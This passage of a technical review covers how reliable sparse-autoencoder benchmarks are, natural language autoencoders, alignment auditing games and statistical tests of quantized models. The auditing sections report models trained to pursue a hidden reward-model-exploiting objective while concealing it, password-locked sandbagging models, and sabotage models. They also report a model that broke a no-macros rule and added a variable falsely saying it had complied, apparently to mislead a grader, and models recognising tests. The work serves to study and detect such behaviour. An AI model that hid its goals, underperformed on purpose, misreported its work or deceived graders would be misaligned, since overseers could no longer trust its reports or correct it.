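| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
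| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone scores two autoencoders once each and wants 95% confidence that they differ. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ itself comes from only five runs, the right multiplier is 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the familiar 1.96:

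$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, $s$ is 0.010, so the scores from single runs of two autoencoders must differ by at least 0.039 to show that one is better. The average score was only 0.025, so another autoencoder would need to score more than two and a half times as high.

Repeating the evaluation helps. With $S$ runs of each autoencoder, the formula becomes $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. Three runs give $2.27\,s$, or 0.023 in this example, and five runs give $1.46\,s$, or 0.015. Chanin quotes smaller multipliers of 1.6 and 1.0, but these don't follow from the formula and would make people too confident in small differences.

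The probing gap between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained and frozen-decoder autoencoders was 0.029, below the 0.035 threshold for telling a single pair of runs apart. They averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but their scores varied more from seed to seed than Chanin's. Some of the apparent match between the two autoencoders may therefore come from the imprecision of the test.

The small standard deviation Chanin reports for automated interpretability is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' results, because it applies to an average over 1,000 latents, not to individual latents.

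### Scores that fall as an autoencoder trains

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Most of the scores rose with training. Targeted probe perturbation instead fell for all four autoencoders when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, but it rose for all four with 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting.

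The spurious correlation removal score fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. With an L0 of 50, the score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured. A developer using this score would have concluded that the autoencoder got steadily worse.

The SAE may have become worse in some respects, because an L0 of 50 or 100 may be low enough to push latents away from the correct features, as happened in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*. A falling score therefore suggests that the metric is bad but doesn't prove it. But scores on sae-probes, RAVEL and automated interpretability all rose over the same training runs, so a general decline in quality is unlikely.

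Chanin used the same runs to measure how well each score separates different autoencoders, dividing the spread in scores across the four autoencoders by the random variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Squared error therefore separates the autoencoders most reliably, although it is a poor guide to whether their features are right.

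Researchers more often compare small variations of one design, so Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance. These were four basic measures such as squared error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. For most scores, the choice of variant explained little of the variation. This is stronger evidence against the scores than the fact that nine of them ranked a different variant first for each seed, because Chanin's calculation of the odds implies that about 13 of 34 would do so if they were pure noise.

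Which variant was best also depended on the score used. The average correlation between the scores' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

### Agreement with known features

A score could be steady and rise with training yet still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five designs and seven levels of L0, and created artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active, for example. The rank correlations with MCC were:

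| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was the most consistent metric, but it soon saturated. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to MCC at its standard setting. It correlated better with quality when the tasks used features too rare to have latents in the dictionary, which suggests that it was detecting some kind of mixing between features.

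Spurious correlation removal did well with 10 latents, but a perfect dictionary scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin built this dictionary from the first 4,096 true directions, with exactly the right strengths. It scored poorly possibly because a perfect dictionary keeps the unwanted attribute in only one or two latents, so zeroing ten also removes eight or nine that represent something else. A dictionary that spreads the attribute over ten latents would lose less. This would also fit the negative correlations when the test zeroes hundreds of latents.

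Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic data, and the correlation for spurious correlation removal at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers that range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained autoencoders, and a rank correlation over five cases can vary that much by chance. The perfect dictionary's low rank is better evidence against the score.

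What counts as quality also depends on the measure. Chanin accepted a score if it agreed with either MCC or $F_1$, and sparse probing agreed much better with MCC. With 16 latents, sparse probing's correlation with $F_1$ on single features was −0.22. A probe can set its own threshold for a latent that fires too often, so sparse probing doesn't penalise the false alarms that lower $F_1$.

### Damaging a real autoencoder on purpose

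Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them on synthetic data. Another experiment covered all six scores by damaging a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One damaged version had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent still fired at the right times but added the wrong direction. Another had random weights throughout, with its threshold set to give the original L0. To save compute, Chanin used a smaller version of some of the tests:

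| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

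The probing and interpretability scores could not detect the shuffled decoder, because they depend only on how the latents fire. For the same reason, a good probing score is no evidence that a latent's direction is right or that steering with it will work. All six scores detected the random weights, but without the control, readers could easily mistake a probing accuracy of 0.74 for a sign of a weak but meaningful dictionary.

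Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did worst in the other tests but did well here, with scores falling almost to zero for both damaged versions. Researchers can use them to detect a broken autoencoder, but they are unreliable for ranking working ones, which is their main use. Chanin recommends avoiding both scores.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable score and attributes this to its larger set of tasks and more careful fitting of classifiers. Because sae-probes doesn't test the decoder, it makes sense to pair it with a test that intervenes on the model. RAVEL is the obvious candidate at layers where trained autoencoders can edit facts, because it was steady, rose with training and detected the shuffled decoder.

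The audit weakens some of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, because the SAEBench scores on which they led included spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. They also led on RAVEL, which held up fairly well. Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

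## Sparse features in investigations of real models

Researchers who investigate a new model often want to learn something they can't specify in advance, such as why it sometimes behaves oddly. Their published investigations are the most direct evidence that learned representations can help with this. A successful investigation shows that a method can work, but not how often it fails, because people seldom write up investigations that found nothing. It also rarely shows whether a simpler method would have found the same thing. Some researchers therefore plant a secret in a model and ask others to find it, so that they can check the findings against a known answer.

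### The hidden-objective auditing game

Marks and colleagues described one of these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so.

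Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed despite extensive efforts. The successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which they needed. Only one team failed, and there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team even if access made no difference.

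Sparse autoencoders did help, because researchers found latents that fired when the model pursued its objective, even in answers to innocuous questions. But simpler methods also revealed the secret. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public copy of the model, describes two. When the original researchers had the model write the user's next message, a role in which it hadn't learned secrecy, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When the model continued a third-person text about an oddly behaving assistant, 11.4% did. Semantic search also succeeded in the same game, which led Marks to conclude that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than researchers had realised.

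### What the sparse features added

AI agents can play the game many times from the same starting point, while human teams can play it only once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

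*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for text that revealed the objective. That could still help a developer who has all the training data, but it is weaker evidence that sparse features can uncover an objective nobody has written about.

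Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested an autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. On their copy, based on Llama 3.3 70B, the simple prompting methods no longer worked. The researchers summed each latent's activation at the start of the assistant's turn over many prompts and examined the 20 strongest. One fired when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it processed text about the fictional study. But in the original Llama, this latent fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An auditor reading an ordinary description of it would probably have dismissed it. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

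The same difficulty affects a later analysis of the public copy. *When are concealment features learned* compares 3,573 pairs of answers, one that conceals the objective and one that confesses it, and reports 43 latents that fire more strongly during concealment. An auditor can't make that comparison without examples of confessions, which already reveal the objective.

### How natural language autoencoders work

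A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the latents in its dictionary, and someone still has to work out what those mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder, released in May 2026, has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
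- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)} \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error and a penalty for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

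A verbalizer with no training on activations produces nonsense, so the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. They then trained both parts on Claude's answers. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8.

The reward depends only on the vector that the reconstructor makes from a description, so a true description and a false one get the same reward if they lead to the same vector. For example, if a description of a passage about Korean court history names a king the passage never mentions, the reconstructor may still produce nearly the right activation, because any king of that dynasty points to the same subject. The verbalizer has also learned to write like a model making sensible guesses, so its false statements sound as plausible as its true ones. *Cycle-consistent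 activation oracles*, which independently proposes almost the same design, gives an example in which a description of the word "She" named Sarah although the text was about Alice.

### How often the descriptions are true

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this risk on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the guesses used in preparation. One version ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to identify the activation. In another version, Claude deliberately wrote false statements about each text. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Even the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement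 learning.

One reason may be that a little correct information is enough to explain much of the variance. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on what each guess said about the last token explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small, older model and a fifth as much data as Anthropic's version, so the rates may not carry over to larger models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about other details. That autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance, less than the Qwen version, whose claims were true much less often.

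Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions are informative in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on a classification test with Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for tracking training than for showing that the tool is needed. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* adds a useful control by swapping descriptions between texts. A text's own description led to a better reconstruction than a swapped one over a wide range of layers, which shows that descriptions carry information about that text.

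The researchers also looked for a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. However, these changes mostly leave names and numbers alone. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) replaced the names, numbers and quotations in descriptions from a Qwen 3.6-27B autoencoder with others of the same kind, and explained variance fell by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Yet a judge model found no support in the text for about 90% of the original details. These false details may be close enough to convey the subject, but they could also have acquired a meaning that a human reader wouldn't guess.

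The same post added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the original text. Their share rose from 12% to 42%, while explained variance stayed at about 0.42. The descriptions became more accurate about the text, but the verbalizer can earn the reward by copying words, so its claims about the model's reasoning may not have become more accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens more than claims that appear once. They derived both rules from claims they could check against the text. Nobody knows how well the rules work for claims about what the model inferred or intended, which matter most to an auditor.

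### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and well before the model replied in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned others.

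This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is the strongest of the cases because the confirmation came from the data, not from another interpretation of the model. Retraining without the examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour. A check for prompts and answers in different languages could also have found them, but only if someone had thought to run it.

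In another case, a tool rigged to give wrong answers returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph of sparse features, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic, but not this reading of the model's intentions.

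A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, although nothing in the model's written output did. The researchers studied this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a toy task in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt says that even numbers earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers incur a penalty, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. Steering with this direction produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one.

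This is good evidence that a description can capture something that affects the answer, but only for that model and prompt. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that it does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The evidence also can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in the original case.

### Measuring awareness of being tested

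A model may recognise a safety test and behave differently without saying so, which makes the test less informative. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this recognition by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens of each answer. It counted an answer as showing awareness if a judge model found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

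An answer counts as aware if the judge flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, about 5% of answers would count as aware. Two researchers agreed with the judge on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that check isn't precise enough to rule out such an error rate. The low rate on ordinary conversations is more reassuring, although tests contain more text that looks like a test. On SWE-bench, the judge accepted a description of the text as "consistent with swebench task format". Recognising a familiar format is weaker evidence of awareness than suspecting that someone is watching how the model behaves.

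Since no one can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changes when it should. On six tests, it rose when they steered the model towards representing its situation as a test and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the measured rate stayed the same or fell on every test, though some differences were within the noise. These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often a model is aware of being tested. The measure can also miss clear cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, and even tokens next to those statements had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

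### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 game to test whether the tool helps an investigator who doesn't know the answer. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with the hidden objective. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the agent identified the objective in 12–15% of runs when it had a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Both kinds of autoencoder were trained on general data that didn't include the invented documents.

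The new tool still had some help in this comparison that it would lack in a real audit. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. A correct description might therefore have come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Such a description still counts as a discovery in the game, but it is less reliable as an account of a particular activation.

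When the agent had access to the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost at once with a simple search for "reward model", and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help when the agent had data from all stages, because the agent then searched mainly in the later ones. It was most useful for connecting odd behaviours to a common cause, and it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours found.

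Even the best agents without training data failed in at least 85% of runs. In a real audit, there is no answer key to identify the successful reports. Cost also limits how much of a model's behaviour an auditor can cover, since the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Audits with several models

A game with one target can't show how often auditors would miss other problems or raise false alarms. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind test of its wider auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the others. However, the three had not been trained to avoid detection, and the test was very small. A process that missed half of all sabotaging models would still catch all three one time in eight.

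Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the study with outside researchers, found sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers useful, but also fragile and easily confounded, so they missed some of the altered models. Those models underperformed unless they received a password, which may not resemble how a model would hide its abilities through its own reasoning.

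*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. With so many targets, researchers can measure how often each tool succeeds instead of relying on a few striking cases. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers.

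## Behavioural tests of pruned and quantized models

Testers also usually check a pruned or quantized model by sending it prompts and reading the answers. Unlike the auditors of hidden objectives, they can ask the original model the same questions, but most reports on compression compare only the two models' average scores.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before quantization and 700 afterwards, but the questions it gets right are not all the same:

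| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 250 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after compression, but 10% of the answers changed, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Researchers call these changes flips. The corrected answers don't help someone who relied on an answer that is now wrong.

Flips also determine how precisely the test measures a difference in accuracy. For two equally accurate models, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. The standard error in the example is therefore

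$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1{,}000}} = 0.01$$

and the 95% interval runs about two percentage points either way. A real loss of nearly two points is compatible with the identical scores. An analyst who treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would get an interval of about four points either way, and could miss even more.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to four bits changed 6.4% of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because 94 of the changes affected accuracy in one direction and 96 in the other.

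### From forgotten images to answer flips

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, rose or fell relative to the change in the model's overall accuracy.

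Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 classes shifted significantly. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes shifted. About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance, so storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which shifted 58 classes, had little or no effect. Two kinds of eight-bit quantization shifted 119 and 144 classes.

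The results for single images are less clear. An image counted as affected if the most common prediction of the pruned models differed from that of the originals. At 50% pruning, 2,193 images were affected, but 16-bit storage affected 2,019, so most of the count at 50% probably has little to do with pruning. At 90% pruning the count rose to 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. Affected images were also hard to begin with. In a study with 85 people, 44% of affected images required a choice between closely related classes and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images in each case.

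Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, extended the question to language models and introduced the term "flips". Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with eight-bit weights caused hardly any flips. Pruning more of a model with Wanda or removing more of its last layers also steadily increased flips, even where accuracy barely changed.

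It seems odd that compression should repair almost as many answers as it breaks. The explanation is that a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a four-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers but 13.2% of its incorrect ones, and some of those landed on the right option. *The Vulnerability Window* describes the process with a simple model. If the original prefers one answer by a margin $m$, and quantization adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to that margin, then

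$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of $3\sigma$ about once in 700. Six quantized reward models followed this curve closely.

### Flips without compression

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement, so any difference from the original matters. They also found that models with many flips did worse in conversations graded by GPT-4. Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even without compression. Rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with which requests are processed together, and this can change the answer when two answers are nearly tied.

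They measured the effect on 25,282 benchmark questions with Llama-3.1-8B Instruct:

| Version | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Original on different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Eight-bit integer weights | 4.5% | −0.11 |
| Eight-bit floating point (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| FP8 for stored attention values only | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| Four-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

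The two FP8 versions flipped nearly the same share of answers, but only one became less accurate. Kübler and colleagues therefore test whether significantly more than half of the flips turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the worked example, exactly half do. If two models were equally accurate, 60 or more out of 100 flips would go in that direction about 3% of the time.

By this test, four-bit weights significantly lowered the scores of the 8B model and a 24B Mistral model, which lost 0.87 points. Setting two of every four weights to zero in the Llama 8B base model also caused a significant loss, 2.59 points even after further training. A four-bit 70B model fell from 57% to 18%, but Kübler and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the serving software, since the loss was much smaller with other software. The eight-bit integer version in the table is borderline. Its average loss was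 not significant, but two tests more sensitive to damage on individual tasks gave p-values of about 0.01, low enough to flag it under the paper's rule.

FP8 has the best record here. In 2025 Kurtić and colleagues called it effectively lossless at every model size, and Kübler and colleagues found no significant loss on any of three models, except when they applied it to stored attention values. FP8 still changes more answers than rounding noise does. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports a test based on flips that passed every shortcut that should leave the output unchanged and failed FP8 weights and FP8 storage. The separation was clean only with special software that gives the same result however requests are grouped, not with the default software.

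### Whether published claims have enough evidence

A small test can miss a sizeable loss, so failing to find damage doesn't prove there is none. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calls for an equivalence test instead. The tester first states the largest acceptable difference, say two points, and calls the models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. In the worked example the interval is 1.6 points either way, so the models pass with a two-point margin but would fail with a one-point margin.

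If two models are equally accurate and 10% of answers flip, an equivalence test with 1,000 questions and a two-point margin will pass only about 28% of the time, because the measured difference has to fall within 0.36 points of zero. An 80% chance of passing takes about 2,140 questions. Singh's formula gives 1,546, but it allows for a miss at only one end of the margin, so the real chance of passing with that many questions is about 60%. Singh's published requirements, such as 2,164 questions for MMLU, are therefore about 28% too low.

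The August 2026 audit applied this standard to 16 claims of near-lossless compression from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or the individual answers for the tasks behind it. Five included too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 were based on enough questions for a two-point margin by Singh's formula. The exception was the claim in the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions against an estimated requirement of 2,010. Some of the ten might fall short with the corrected formula, and Singh had to estimate every flip rate from other models. Singh criticizes the reporting of the claims more than the size of the tests, and does not call any claim false.

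Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between an original and a quantized model on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers still flipped in 128 of those. The median flip rate was 4.8% for recent releases from one vendor and 13.7% for older community versions, so methods have improved. But 78% of the recent comparisons were too small to show either equivalence or a loss.

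A single run is weak evidence that one compression method is better than another. GPTQ and AWQ, for example, both use a small sample of text to determine how to round the weights. Singh ran each with five different samples on four models and two benchmarks, and the better method depended on the sample in five of the eight model-benchmark pairs.

### Studies that find little harm

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) provides the strongest case that quantization can be nearly harmless. Its method gives each layer its own number of bits, with more for the layers that are most sensitive to rounding. Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters kept at least 99% of their average benchmark accuracy with 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight. The larger models also kept 99.1% to 99.9% with four bits in every layer.

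They set a stricter goal as well, that the compressed model should give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. For distributions $p$ and $q$, they measure the overlap

$$\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

If the original model gives two words probabilities of 70% and 30% and the compressed model gives them 68% and 32%, the overlap between the two distributions is 0.98. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of decisions that flip is about one minus this overlap, across nine families of compression methods. Helcig and colleagues aimed for an overlap of 0.985 to 0.99, which took 5.0 to 6.6 bits.

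The averages also hide some larger losses on individual tests. With four bits throughout, Qwen3-8B kept 97.6% of its average accuracy, but its score on one version of MMLU fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. Llama-3.3-70B met the 99% target at 3.6 bits but lost 2.5 points on a harder version of that test. On mathematics problems, the four-bit Qwen3-8B generated 2.9% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the 5.7-bit version generated no more than the original.

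### Rating whole answers

Benchmarks with a single correct answer are of little use for detecting whether an explanation or a program got worse. Kaplan's seven-point ratings cover whole answers. For each of 220 prompts, the September 2026 study compares the rating of the compressed model's answer with the average rating of two answers from the original model. The difference between the ratings of the original's two answers shows how much ratings vary by chance. The study also tests a method of speeding up the original that provably leaves its output distribution unchanged, so a clear difference in ratings there would point to a fault in the experiment.

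At four bits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.01 points above the original, with a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.12, well inside the 0.3-point limit that Kaplan had set in advance. Llama-3.1-8B also passed. The results for separate subjects are less certain. For Chinese, the interval on Qwen runs from −0.42 to 0.10, so a loss of more than 0.3 points is still possible.

At three bits both models were clearly worse, and by different amounts in different subjects:

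| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Chinese prose | −0.91 | −2.02 |
| Short Python functions | −0.84 | −3.11 |
| Hard mathematics and programming | −1.11 | −1.86 |
| Arithmetic word problems | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The arithmetic problems were too easy to reveal much. Repetition made up more than a tenth of the text in 23% of the three-bit Llama's answers, compared with 7% of the original model's. For Qwen the figure was only 1%.

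These losses are consistent with Helcig and colleagues' good results at 3.3 to 3.6 bits, because their models were several times larger and their method carefully chose each layer's precision, while Kaplan's three-bit method used no sample text. Kaplan's results count against overlap as a measure of quality. For the three-bit models, the overlap on an answer correlated at only about 0.2 with how much worse the answer was. Changing a digit can ruin a calculation, whereas replacing a word in an essay with a synonym usually does no harm.

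### CompressionBench

Perplexity can mislead in the same way, especially when someone is optimising for it. In *CompressionBench*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (November 2026) gave six AI coding agents eight hours each to fit a large model into a fixed amount of storage, and scored their attempts by perplexity. They then also tested the models on 50 questions from each of GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

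All 18 submissions kept at least 80% of the original model's accuracy and passed the other checks when they had room for roughly 3.4 to 3.8 bits per original weight, but 11 of 18 did with room for 2.3 to 2.5 bits. The submissions with the lowest perplexity on each task averaged 77.3% accuracy, versus 79.6% for the originals, so agents that tried to minimize perplexity usually produced capable models.

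In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 compressed Qwen3.8 27B to about 2.5 bits per weight and trained the result to imitate the original. Perplexity improved over successive versions, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72%. Scores on programming and general knowledge rose, so an average over the three tests would also have hidden much of the loss. The agent had tested generated answers earlier in the run but didn't repeat the test on the last versions.

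The number of correct answers fell from 44 to 36, and whether that fall is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If eight went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 14 went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, it would do so about 12% of the time. The same caution applies to another run, in which three versions had almost the same perplexity but answered 111, 104 and 115 of the 150 questions correctly.

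Two agents pruned their models heavily, which led to failures that were easier to recognise. The pruned models often repeated themselves or stopped partway through a program. These failures don't show up in perplexity because it scores each token given the correct preceding text, whereas a model writing its own answer has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Social groups and safety

An average can also hide a change that affects one group of people. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13–14% of responses changed on two multiple-choice tests, and 21% changed between biased and unbiased on a test of longer conversations. The multiple-choice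 results are more reliable because the conversation figure depends on a classifier that wrongly detected many changes on some of the other tests.

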